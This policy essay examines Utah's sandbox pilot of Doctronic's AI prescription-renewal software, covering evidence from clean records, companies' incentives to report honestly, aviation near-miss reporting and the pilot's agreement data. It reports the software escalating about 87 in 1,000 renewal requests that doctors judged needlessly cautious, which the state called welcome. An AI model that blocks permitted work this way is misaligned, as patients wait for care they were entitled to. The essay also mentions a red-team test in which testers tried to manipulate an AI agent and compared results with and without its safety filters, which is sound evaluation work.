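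Even a well-documented clean record may not distinguish a safer system from a more dangerous one. Kaur gives the example of a benchmark with 520 test prompts. If the true harm rate is 1 in 1,000, all 520 will be clean about 59% of the time. If the rate is half that, they will all be clean about 77% of the time, so a clean result barely helps to tell the two apart. A single failure is much more informative when harms are rarer. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, one observed harm in the same benchmark carries about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result. For common harms, such as those with a rate of 1 in 100, the clean result carries more evidence. This is a good reason for regulators to collect detailed incident reports on rare harms rather than rely on monthly totals.

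A regulator could also set the acceptable risk and let the test results determine how many cases are needed, rather than fixing the number in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a method that keeps updating an upper bound on the chance of a failure nobody has yet seen. Testing stops only when that bound falls below the agreed limit.

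### Clean records under human review

All of these figures describe the system that was operating during the trial. If a clinician checks every decision, that system is the software and the clinician together. A patient is harmed only if the software makes a dangerous mistake and the clinician misses it.

Suppose the warfarin software proposes a dangerous dose in 2% of cases and the nurse catches 95% of those. Only one patient in 1,000 then receives a dangerous dose, so 250 cases will probably pass without one. If the company removes the nurse, about five patients in every 250 will receive a dangerous dose. The company could not have predicted this from the earlier clean record, because software that almost never made mistakes would have produced the same record.

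The error rates of the software and the nurse can't be tested separately and then multiplied, because both rely on what the patient tells them. A patient who doesn't mention an antibiotic misleads both at once. So if each fails once in 100 cases, the pair may fail together more often than once in 10,000. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes the more general point that when a system fails only if every component fails, and the failures may be related in any way, testing the components separately gives no advantage over testing the system as a whole.

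Full review can still produce good evidence about the software if someone records what it proposed before the clinician corrected it, and how serious each mistake was. *MARLA* describes a similar approach in a European sandbox pilot with Covenance, an Italian start-up whose AI agent helps companies assess data-protection risks. The testers tried to manipulate the system and reported the results with and without its safety filters, so the officials could see how vulnerable the underlying system was and how much the filters helped.

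In the warfarin trial, the equivalent would be to count dangerous proposals as well as dangerous doses. If none of 250 proposals were dangerous, the 1.2% bound would apply to the software itself, as long as the nurse would have recognised a dangerous one. That is a big assumption, because a nurse who sees the software's answer first may go along with it, especially after hundreds of routine cases. For at least a sample of patients, the nurse should therefore choose a dose before seeing the software's.

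### Results that are hard to classify

Usable safety knowledge includes negative results. If the warfarin software causes more bleeding than ordinary clinics do, other states need to know before they approve something similar. *MARLA* lists keeping negative results among the conditions for learning from experiments. The company has a strong incentive to withhold this result, but a programme that publishes only successes misleads outsiders even if every published figure is correct.

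A trial that ends for lack of users usually produces no safety knowledge, because too few people have used the product to reveal much about harm. It may still provide information about demand or administration. Allen describes an international scheme for testing financial products in several countries at once. It received 38 applications, nine firms passed the assessment, and two reached live testing. The main lesson was how hard it is for one firm to satisfy several regulators, which is useful but provides very little evidence about whether the products were safe.

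Lessons about legal procedure are regulatory learning, but they too fall outside safety knowledge. In the Covenance pilot, the company had to pay all the computing costs of testing, which limited how much testing anyone could do. Regulators could use that lesson to design better sandboxes, which might later yield better safety findings. Utah also discovered the malpractice disclaimer in Doctronic's terms, but that discovery concerned who pays after an injury and didn't show how to prevent one.

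A confidential finding that leads to a fix counts as a changed condition, not as usable safety knowledge, because it helps only the people inside the agreement. Suppose the regulator learns about the antibiotic problem, keeps it secret and makes the company fix its software. Some patients are safer, but a clinic in the next state may go on making the same mistake. The finding becomes usable if the regulator later publishes even a short anonymous summary with enough detail to act on.

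### What officials learn informally

This standard may seem too strict to people who run such programmes, because little of what officials learn from them appears in published reports. An official who has spent a year reading an AI company's logs will probably ask the next applicant better questions, and may spot a bad clause in a draft law. In the World Bank's survey, about 73% of regulators said that running a sandbox had helped build their capacity to deal with new financial technology, and about 85% said it had helped them judge whether their rules were appropriate.

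These figures deserve some weight, although they come from regulators assessing their own programmes and nobody can check what the officials learned. The agency may also lose that knowledge when the officials leave.

Regulators can often learn informally without relaxing any rules, which is a harder problem for the programmes. The same survey found that the vast majority of regulators' interactions with industry took place outside the sandbox. Singapore's financial regulator gave guidance to about 140 firms in connection with its sandbox, and 75% of the applications it received were later withdrawn or allowed to proceed without a sandbox. Allen concludes that loosening regulations "is not a prerequisite for regulatory learning".

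That conclusion is probably too quick for a case like Doctronic's, where the law forbids the activity that officials want to observe. Meetings can't show them how automated renewals turn out for real patients. But if an agreement mainly helps officials understand the technology better, they could have learned much of that through ordinary conversations. The case for relief rests mainly on evidence that only a live trial can produce, and outsiders can judge that evidence only if officials record and publish it.

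## Why relief might buy honest information, and why it might not

The case for trading relief for evidence rests on five premises:

1. The deployer knows things about its system that the regulator needs to know.
2. It would not disclose them unprompted.
3. Relief is worth enough to the deployer to change that.
4. The regulator can check what the deployer tells it.
5. The regulator can act on what it learns.

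The trade fails if any of these assumptions is false. For example, if a company would have told the state everything anyway, the state gives up enforcement without learning anything more.

In a case like Doctronic's, relief is supposed to permit the activity that officials want to observe and to make the company candid. It achieves the first aim as soon as a patient renews a prescription, but it is much less certain to make the company candid.

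### What the deployer knows and might keep to itself

No regulator could reconstruct Doctronic's logs of its software's decisions from outside. But a regulator also needs to know what happened to the patients, and Doctronic may never hear that one ended up in hospital. The hospital probably doesn't know that software renewed the drug, so someone has to join the two sets of records.

Companies are unlikely to volunteer their failures, but the state may not need to offer relief to learn about them. A legislature can make reporting compulsory, as the federal government does for crashes of automated cars. William Reynard, who directed an aviation reporting system at NASA, gives the best reply to this objection. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, he says that compulsory schemes may produce more data, but that people tend to fill in the blanks on a form and stop there, while volunteers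 are more likely to explain why something happened.

That reply helps Utah less than it might seem to. Doctronic chose to sign its agreement, but since then it has had to submit monthly reports covering a list of required items. Those reports could easily be superficial in the way Reynard describes.

### The price of bad news

Relief is worth a lot to a company that cannot lawfully operate without it. That explains why companies sign agreements to get it, but it doesn't show that they will be honest afterwards.

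Suppose a company discovers a serious fault in its system. Let *V* be the value of the agreement to the company, and *r* the chance that the state ends the agreement if the company reports the fault. Let *d* be the chance that the state discovers the fault if the company hides it, in which case the company loses the agreement and pays an extra penalty, *P*. On these considerations alone, reporting is the better choice if

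*rV* < *d*(*V* + *P*), or *r* < *d*(1 + *P*/*V*)

If the agreement is worth $10 million, the penalty is $1 million and the state has a 10% chance of discovering a hidden fault, the company should report only if it puts the risk of cancellation below 11%. If the agreement is worth $100 million, the threshold falls to 10.1%. More generous relief therefore attracts more companies without making them more honest, and may make them slightly less so. Honesty depends more on how likely the state is to find hidden faults and how it treats reported ones.

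Real companies also care about their patients and reputations, and a hidden fault may get worse. But the calculation shows that the Office's unrestricted power to cancel Doctronic's contract, while it protects patients, also gives the company a reason to keep quiet about a fault that might alarm officials.

The state can't give up the power to end an agreement, because it may need to stop a dangerous system. But it could promise that a company which promptly reports a fault will normally get time to fix it, and that concealment will normally end the agreement. Utah's cure periods and plans for fixing breaches partly do this.

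Renewal creates a similar problem. Utah's agreements last up to a year at a time, so a company's later reports also serve as its application for an extension. The company can improve them without lying, by classifying a doubtful case as a minor disagreement or describing a fault only after fixing it. Defenders of the programme could reply that a company hoping for several extensions, and eventually a permanent change in the law, needs to keep officials' trust. This is a good reason not to falsify figures, but a weaker one for volunteering an embarrassing case that nobody else knows about.

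Relief also leaves patients free to sue, and a frank account of what went wrong could help a patient's lawyer, if the lawyer can obtain it. Reynard observes that fear of liability distorts accident investigations because admitting error can be so costly.

### Which companies apply

A company that expects poor results has little reason to invite a regulator to watch. Applying also takes lawyers, time and some familiarity with government, which favours well-connected firms. The companies in a sandbox may therefore be safer than the industry as a whole, or simply better at dealing with officials.

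If participating companies are safer than others, their good results are weak evidence of what would happen if the state opened the market to everyone. Their bad results are more informative, because if a careful, well-funded company harms patients, a careless one probably will too. Clinical trials have the same bias when they recruit the best hospitals, and researchers still learn from them. But companies have the most reason to hide their bad results.

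Saule Omarova, a law professor, objects that financial sandboxes examine products one firm at a time and so neglect risks to the whole system. The same objection applies to medicine. A trial with a few hundred patients can't show what happens when most of a state's pharmacies receive renewals from the same model and it makes the same mistake everywhere. Supporters can fairly answer that a small trial before a wide launch is better than none. But then officials should treat the trial as a way to find obvious problems early, not as proof that the product is ready for everyone.

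### Whether the regulator can check

A regulator can catch widespread falsification by checking a random sample of records, but a small sample will often miss a few serious errors. Suppose a company handles 1,000 renewals and hides 100 bad ones. An auditor who examines 50 randomly chosen records is almost certain to find at least one of them. If the company hides only five, the chance falls to about 23%.

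The auditor also has to choose the sample. Doctronic's contract requires excerpts from a random sample of cases, but the company supplies those excerpts. Utah's new duty to audit participants could fix this if auditors draw cases directly from the logs. Complaints that patients send straight to the Office provide another check.

The regulator may not want to look hard. Hilary Allen warns that an agency can become a "cheerleader" for the firms in its sandbox, and her warning applies to any agency with its own reputation at stake. For example, after the US government fired three-quarters of the country's air traffic controllers following a strike in 1981, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, frequently cited falling reports of near mid-air collisions as a sign that flying was at least as safe as before.

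A consumer group, the Aviation Consumer Action Project, was sceptical and obtained the raw reports under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, the group found many near misses that had never reached the FAA's database. The FAA later raised its count from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984. The corrected counts rose by 24% between those two years, compared with about 5% for the original counts.

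Moore attributes the gap to reports that FAA staff had not investigated or had not sent to headquarters, so it could have arisen without anyone falsifying anything. An agency may not check its figures when it likes what they show. Utah's medical board does not depend on the pilot's success, so it can play a role like the consumer group's, but only if its members can see the underlying records.

### Whether the regulator will act

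On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close together near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) "could have used any time", FlightGlobal reported.

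The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* reports that the FAA did not sufficiently analyse the data or act in time, and that it ignored recommendations from its own local controllers. The NTSB included these failures in the probable cause of the accident. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, board members also heard that managers had often discouraged staff from filing reports because the reports made their facility look bad.

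The FAA example is a serious objection to any scheme that treats information as the main obstacle to safety. The FAA had far more data than Utah's Office is ever likely to have. It also had full power to move a helicopter route, while the Office can't change a general rule on its own.

A defender of relief might answer that information at least makes action possible, and that a regulator running one small pilot is less likely to overlook a warning than one watching thousands of flights. Both points are fair, and they are reasons for an agreement to name in advance the findings that would trigger a pause or a change, so that a response doesn't depend on someone noticing a pattern.

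### Lawsuits as another source of information

Lawsuits reveal some of what regulators want to know. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its employees under oath, a process called discovery. This doesn't require liability relief or the company's voluntary cooperation. The injured person starts the lawsuit, so it doesn't depend on the company noticing the harm.

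Discovery can reveal faults that regulators miss. After Brooke Melton died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in 2010, her parents sued General Motors. Their expert took ignition switches apart and found that the company had changed a faulty switch without changing its part number. But the family settled confidentially in 2013, and General Motors did not begin to recall the cars until February 2014, nearly four years after her death.

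The case shows both what lawsuits can uncover and why they're unreliable as a warning system. They take years and often end confidentially. They also begin with an injury serious enough to justify the cost of a lawyer, so they reveal almost nothing about near misses. A patient who notices a wrong prescription renewal and throws the pills away has no claim worth bringing, although the same error could kill the next patient.

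Utah can't count on lawsuits to reveal what Doctronic's reports leave out, especially as the company's terms steer patients' claims into arbitration.

### Near-collision reports, with and without immunity

Aviation is the best case for studying the exchange of relief for information, because American regulators have offered, withdrawn and redesigned such relief since the 1950s. In 1956 the Civil Aeronautics Board invited airmen to report near mid-air collisions, anonymously if they wished, and promised not to use the reports against anyone. Three years later the Board decided that more reports would only repeat what it already had, and the Federal Aviation Agency's *Special Civil Air Regulation SR-416A* (1959) replaced the scheme with the agency's own investigations.

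That agency, which had become the FAA, tried again on 1 January 1968. It had heard that many pilots were not reporting near collisions because they feared punishment, so it promised to take no action against anyone involved in a near collision that a participant reported, even if the report revealed a violation. It also offered to keep names confidential on request. By the end of the year, the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968) described reporting under the policy as successful.

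The reports showed that most of the hazardous near misses in 1968 happened in crowded airspace near large airports, where aircraft under air traffic control mixed with others flying by sight, according to a chronology on Aireform. The FAA took steps to reduce the danger. It then extended the immunity to the end of 1971 to measure whether those steps worked, according to its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969).

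After that, the immunity lapsed. In *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972), the FAA still asked pilots for reports and said it would try to respond constructively rather than with discipline, but this apparently did not reassure them. The number of reports "fell dramatically" (Eisenbraun, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, 1980), and the FAA abandoned the programme because it received too few to be useful.

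This is about as close as the history comes to a direct test, since the same agency sought the same kind of report with immunity and then without it. It supports the premise that relief can get people to disclose information. But Eisenbraun gives no counts and relies on a 1979 congressional hearing at which pilots' and controllers' groups were defending immunity. The 1972 notice also dropped the earlier offer to withhold names, so pilots may have stopped reporting partly because they had lost confidentiality.

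A 1974 crash showed how keeping safety information within one airline can endanger passengers on others. On 1 December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

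The FAA started a broader reporting programme in 1975 and again offered to waive discipline. This time the relief wasn't enough, because pilots did not trust their reports to the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power over pilots, to take over. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and reports rose about tenfold. *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, a summary of its first quarter, counted 1,464 reports and 130 alerts about possible hazards.

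Both versions offered a waiver, so the new recipient probably explains much of the increase. Pilots' and controllers' organisations also agreed to recommend the NASA version to their members, which may explain some of it.

### How NASA's system works

An airline pilot who descends below the altitude a controller assigned can describe the mistake on a NASA form, on paper or online. Anyone else can report too, including controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators. To qualify for relief, the pilot must file within 10 days of the violation, or of the date they knew or should have known about it. The current terms are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

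NASA first checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident and, if so, passes it to the authorities with the pilot's name attached. Otherwise, an analyst reads it and may call the pilot for more detail. NASA then stamps the strip of the form that identifies the pilot and returns it as a receipt, keeping no copy. It also deletes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to ask for their identities, and its rules forbid it to use the report in an enforcement case.

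The FAA may still learn about the descent from someone else, such as the controller. It can then investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule. But if the pilot produces the stamped strip, the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This relief is unavailable if the violation was deliberate, involved a crime or an accident, or showed that the pilot was not competent to fly. It is also unavailable to anyone whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. (Controllers have a separate programme.)

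The original waiver was broader because one person's report protected everyone involved and led the FAA to drop its investigation. In 1979 the agency's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver. He said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years, during which the FAA had completed 324. At least one airline was handing its pilots blank forms and telling them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

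Pilots' groups admitted that some people abused the waiver but thought the information was worth it. John Burton, the congressman who led the oversight committee, pointed out that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed only because the FAA had not asked NASA in time whether a report existed. The two sides settled on the narrower relief. Reynard thinks this compromise probably saved the programme. He also suggests that a reporting system might survive without waiving penalties, but not without the ban on using a report against the person who wrote it.

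The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts. In one early case, a controller at Las Vegas cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet on a moonless night, then directed the aircraft towards high ground. The pilot had to ask at least three times for the minimum safe altitude, which was 4,800 feet. This was the second report of the same problem, and NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas.

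That change protected every pilot using the airport, including those who had never filed a report. NASA also says its reports contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. The FAA and its critics disagreed about how much of the reported information was new. In 1979 Bond said his regional directors had unanimously told him the system had supplied no significant useful data they did not already have.

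### What voluntary reports cannot measure

Voluntary reports can reveal a hazard, but they can't show how common it is, because nobody knows how many pilots made the same mistake and kept quiet, or how many flights passed without a problem. The waiver also biases the reports, because people have most reason to file when they think someone else has noticed their violation. NASA warns users of its *ASRS Database Online* that it doesn't verify the reports.

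Trends are just as hard to interpret. Reports to a programme for charter operators fell in 2025. The foundation that runs it, ACSF, suggested better safety as one explanation, but warned that employees might simply be reporting less (AIN, *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops*, 2025). The following year, ACSF (2026) concluded that its data could show where risk was concentrated but not how much risk had changed.

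An agreement like Doctronic's has the advantage that the company knows how many renewals its software handled, so it can divide known errors by total cases. Officials could get both rates and explanations by combining these figures with detailed incident reports.

### What one-company agreements lack

In February 2026 the aviation reporting system received reports from thousands of pilots and hundreds of controllers and mechanics. If a pilot says nothing about a near miss, the other pilot or the controller may report it. In Utah, by contrast, a single company writes the monthly report, and its managers decide how to describe a failure.

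Pilots also report to a neutral recipient, NASA, which can't suspend a licence and doesn't need to attract airlines to the country. Utah's Office negotiates the agreements, promotes the programme, receives the reports and can cancel the contract. Experience in 1975 suggests that even a sincere promise of leniency may not overcome people's distrust of an agency with that much power over them.

Perhaps the most important difference is that aviation ties relief to each report. Disclosing an honest mistake makes a pilot safer from punishment. Doctronic receives its relief for signing an agreement and following its terms, so disclosing a serious mistake can only put that relief at risk. Aviation's voluntary disclosure programme is a closer model for companies. The FAA's *Compliance and Enforcement Actions (CEA)* (2016) describes incentives for aviation businesses to find and correct their own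 violations, which reward a company for dealing with a particular failure.

Utah's agreements have an advantage over NASA's system because they can show what happens when software does something that the law reserves for people. NASA's system can't show this because it forgives accidental breaches of rules that stay in force. Utah could still borrow from aviation by inviting the pharmacists who fill Doctronic's prescriptions, and the doctors who review them, to report errors to a university with no power over the company. Confidentiality would be harder to protect than it is for pilots because, with only one company and perhaps a handful of reviewing doctors, Doctronic might guess who wrote a report even after the university had removed the name.

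## What the Doctronic prescription pilot has shown

Doctronic's prescription pilot is the fullest test so far of Utah's exchange. The state announced it in January 2026, but the software had started renewing prescriptions in December 2025, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026). After a year, the public knows roughly how often the company's own doctors agree with the software, but very little about what happened to the patients. The state has also tightened the pilot's rules, mostly because outsiders objected to what they read in the contract and the drug list.

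### Three phases of shrinking review

When the parties signed the contract, the approved list had 192 drugs in nine groups, including heart medicines, eye drops and mental health drugs. To renew a prescription, a patient photographs the old bottle or label, and the software checks it against the pharmacy database. If the database holds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over. Otherwise, the patient answers questions about what the drug is for and whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests the drug requires.

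Doctors check less of this work as the pilot goes on. In phase one of the contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a doctor reviews every prescription for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the software sends the prescription first and a doctor reviews it afterwards. In phase three, doctors review only 5–10% of renewals each month. (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, which does not match the contract.)

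Phase three also includes a yearly review of clinical outcomes. The contract lasts twelve months, so that review could hardly take place without an extension.

Doctronic's proposal lists three measures for phase one: how many requests the software approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy's system. None of them measures harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells the public that a clinical AI tool ordinarily has to "meet a numeric agreement rate" before review becomes lighter, and that anyone can find the standard in the published contract. Doctronic's contract sets no pass mark for the agreement rate or the other two measures. The state may have set an agreement rate privately, but outsiders can't tell whether a given rate is good enough.

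The Office later raised the number of renewals required. Doctronic could originally leave phase one after 250 renewals in total, but now each of the nine drug groups has to reach 250 before it can move on, for a total of at least 2,250. Deseret News (2026) reported in late April that the company had not yet met the new threshold.

The new rule was an improvement because under the old one, Doctronic could have filled most of its quota with blood-pressure pills and then automated renewals for blood thinners after only a handful of blood thinner cases. But the groups are still broad. Aspirin and rivaroxaban, a much riskier blood thinner, are in the same group, so 250 renewals that were mostly for aspirin could qualify both drugs for automation.

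The Office also now counts prescriptions rather than patients, the unit used in the contract. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. A group of 250 prescriptions may therefore come from far fewer than 250 people, in which case officials learn correspondingly less about how the software handles different patients.

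### The first five months in numbers

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review a recommendation agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9%, that doctor asked for more information, such as laboratory results, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

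For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows.

| What happened | Requests |
| --- | --- |
| **The software recommended renewal** | **720** |
| The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| **The software escalated the request** | **280** |
| The doctor agreed that it should | 193 |
| The doctor thought it was overcautious | 87 |

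These results are worse than the figure given at launch. In January a state spokesperson cited company data showing that the software's recommendations matched those of human doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). That figure probably came from Doctronic's study of urgent-care visits, so the software may not have got worse since then. But anyone relying on it would have expected fewer than ten disagreements per 1,000 recommendations, while the first reviewers in Utah questioned about 90.

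The Office accepted the 87 unnecessary escalations. It wrote in its data sheet that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system and that the Office was in no rush to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. But Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests.

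That might help patients who wait for a doctor without needing to. It would also change the software the doctors had been checking, so the published agreement rates might no longer apply. Michelle Mello warned of a similar problem, "scope creep," in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Once people have accepted an AI system, she warned, its maker may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it faced at the start.

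Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases behind the May percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Some counts became public in October, when the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained data that Doctronic had reported to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), which relays the counts, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both doctors disagreed with the AI and there were safety concerns.

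The first two counts are hard to reconcile with the May data. If the software had recommended renewal for 72% of 2,317 requests, it would have recommended about 1,670 renewals, nearly three times as many as it completed. Perhaps many people dropped out, failed the identity check or wanted a drug that was not on the list, and the 72% covers only requests that reached a decision. The software may have become more cautious over the summer, or "completed" may mean something narrower than "recommended". These explanations have quite different implications for how well the service works, but an outsider can't choose between them without knowing how the terms are defined.

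The 13 disagreements fit the earlier results better. If 3% of recommendations were endorsed by neither doctor, 13 such cases would imply about 430 recommendations in total, which is consistent with fewer than 600 completed renewals.

### Why 97% agreement is not a safety rate

Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the software's decisions. They had professional reasons to be careful, and the results suggest that they did not approve everything automatically, since they questioned 9% of its recommendations and criticised 31% of its escalations. But Doctronic needed high agreement to move to the next phase, and fewer escalations would save its doctors' time.

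The 97% figure also depends on which cases were reviewed twice. A second doctor reviewed a recommendation only after the first had questioned it, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If a second doctor had also reviewed the 655 recommendations that the first one endorsed, and had questioned 9% of those, both doctors would have endorsed only about 596 of the 720 recommendations, or 83%. This example is hypothetical, since nobody has published such a test.

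The Office defends the figures by arguing that doctors also disagree with one another. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's presentation to the medical licensing board, officials wrote that reviewers agreed with the AI "as often as they agree with each other". This is plausible, because the second doctor overruled the first in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. If doctors often differ about what information a renewal needs, a 91% agreement rate may be close to the best any system could achieve. But confirming this would require two doctors to judge the same sample of cases independently, including the easy ones.

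Missing information is a more serious problem. The reviewers used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate, so the data sheet would count a dangerous renewal as a success if that information left out a new diagnosis and the doctor didn't know about it.

In August 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and several other institutions noted in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that Doctronic's public materials do not show that the system can see a patient's laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic. Nonalgorithmic gives levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart-failure drug, as examples of medicines on the list that need blood tests for safe use.

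The most useful result for planning the later phases may be that neither doctor endorsed the recommendation in 22 of every 1,000 requests. In phase one, a doctor can stop these 22 before they reach the pharmacy. In phase two, a doctor would find them only after they had reached it. In phase three, a random sample of 5–10% would include only one or two of them. Some of the 22 would be harmless, for example if the doctors only wanted a recent test result that turned out to be normal. The published data doesn't show how many would have hurt someone.

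### Reported harm and missing benefits

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy announced that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incident. Doctronic had also used a published medical risk scale to analyse the cases in which its software and the supervising clinicians disagreed. The reported cases fell into the categories "no risk", "minor risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk".

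This is mildly reassuring, because if the software had been making grossly dangerous recommendations, some would probably have appeared among the disagreements and given the Office grounds to stop the pilot. But the company supplied the analysis, which could grade only the mistakes its doctors had noticed.

The Office also didn't describe any of the cases. A hospital considering similar software can't learn from the public count, or from a label such as "minor risk", which drug was involved or what the software overlooked. Each of the 13 cases that became public in October could be written up as a one-paragraph incident report giving the drug and the doctors' concern. These reports would identify no patient and might show other developers which questions their software should ask.

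An outside security test found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the Office concluded that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

Doctronic has said publicly that there have been no adverse events, according to Nonalgorithmic. Fewer than 600 renewals were completed. Even if none of them caused serious harm, the true rate of serious harm with doctors checking the software's work could still be as high as 1 in 200, by the calculation for clean records.

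The state has even less evidence of the pilot's benefits, because the Office and Doctronic agreed to postpone measuring most of them until later phases. The Office acknowledged in its three-month update that it did "not yet have robust evidence on benefits". It had received anecdotes about patients who liked that the service was available at all hours and in several languages. Some pharmacists also found the service convenient when a customer's prescription had run out.

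Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that people's failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription. Renewing prescriptions in minutes could plausibly reduce that friction. To find out, the state would need to check whether Doctronic's patients run out of their drugs less often than similar patients elsewhere. It could do this fairly cheaply with pharmacy records, and wouldn't have to wait for the software to work unsupervised. Pavelle says that repeat use is "off the charts", which suggests that people like the service, but some of those customers might have renewed their prescriptions anyway.

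The delay in measuring benefits has made it harder for state officials to decide whether to accept some additional risk in exchange for easier access. They have not measured either the risk or the access very well.

### The medical board's demand

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. (The Associated Press dated the letter to March, when the Office's director explained the pilot to the board.) The signers argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because a doctor may need to change the dose, look for side effects or stop a drug that no longer works. A patient who keeps renewing without such a check could remain on outdated treatment "for months or years".

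They also objected that the state had not consulted them, and wanted medical professionals to review every future proposal before launch. According to ABC News, a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the refill programme.

The heads of the Office and the licensing division refused the next day. In their reply, which the Utah Department of Commerce published, they wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the state had adopted many of the reviewers' suggestions. They also complained that the board had bypassed the open meetings law by writing its letter outside a public session.

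The officials' main argument was that a doctor still reviewed every renewal. This was a good answer to the claim that the pilot was endangering patients in April, but a much weaker answer to the board's general objection, which applies most strongly to the later phases. The officials said Doctronic would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one before starting phase two, but they didn't define the term.

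Doctronic told KUER that it was taking part in the process "as designed" (*Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, 2026). In the same article, Aaron, a critic of the pilot, urged the state to suspend and redesign it. He wanted AI adoption to be safe for patients and to generate usable long-term information, and he worried that moving too fast would damage public trust.

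Public Citizen (2026) supported the suspension in May. It warned that doctors with a long queue of AI recommendations may start to approve them without proper review, and asked medical boards to require records of when clinicians override the software. The May data partly addresses this concern, because Doctronic's doctors did object to some recommendations, but they had only a small number of cases at that stage.

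The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, wrote to the board in June. It was open to AI that reduces paperwork but opposed automatic renewals without independent evidence of safety. It argued that agreement rates do not by themselves show that the software is safe to use alone, and that evaluators should also check whether it misses important clinical problems, wrongly refuses refills or works less well for disadvantaged groups.

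On the evidence, the College was right about the agreement rates. That doesn't mean the state should have stopped the pilot in phase one, when a doctor was approving each prescription and suspension would also have ended the data collection. But the College's objections are strong reasons to delay phase two until an independent reviewer has checked the results.

### The compromise over health records

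Many of the doctors' objections concern which patient records the software can access. The pharmacy database mostly shows which drugs a patient has received. A full health record might show that a patient's kidneys are failing, that she is pregnant, or that a hospital stopped the drug last month.

On 6 May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three options in a policy memorandum. It could allow a renewal only if Doctronic had retrieved the patient's record or the patient had agreed to a free telehealth appointment. It could require Doctronic to recommend one of these steps but let patients decline both. Or it could leave the pilot unchanged.

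The Office chose the second option. Doctronic would have to make the recommendation on a patient's first or second visit and record the reason if the patient declined. Officials worried that a strict requirement would exclude the approximately 22% of Utah adults who have no regular doctor and might benefit most from the service. They expected the recorded reasons to show what keeps patients from sharing their records, which could be useful well beyond this pilot.

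They also argued that human prescribers often work without full records. A busy clinic may approve refills in batches, and a Utah pharmacist can give emergency refills of many drugs without consulting a doctor. Requiring Doctronic to work from a full record would therefore hold it to a higher standard than some of its human competitors.

The Office also acknowledged the weakness of this comparison. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. A long medical history is also most useful for chronic disease, which most of Doctronic's patients have.

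The Office's other main reason is less convincing. It argued that a strict requirement would add little safety because the approved list already excludes "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring". But later in the same memorandum, it proposed that Doctronic hold current laboratory results before releasing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all affect clotting. It also wanted a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic. All four drugs were on the list, so if they need laboratory results, the list did not exclude every drug for which a record would matter.

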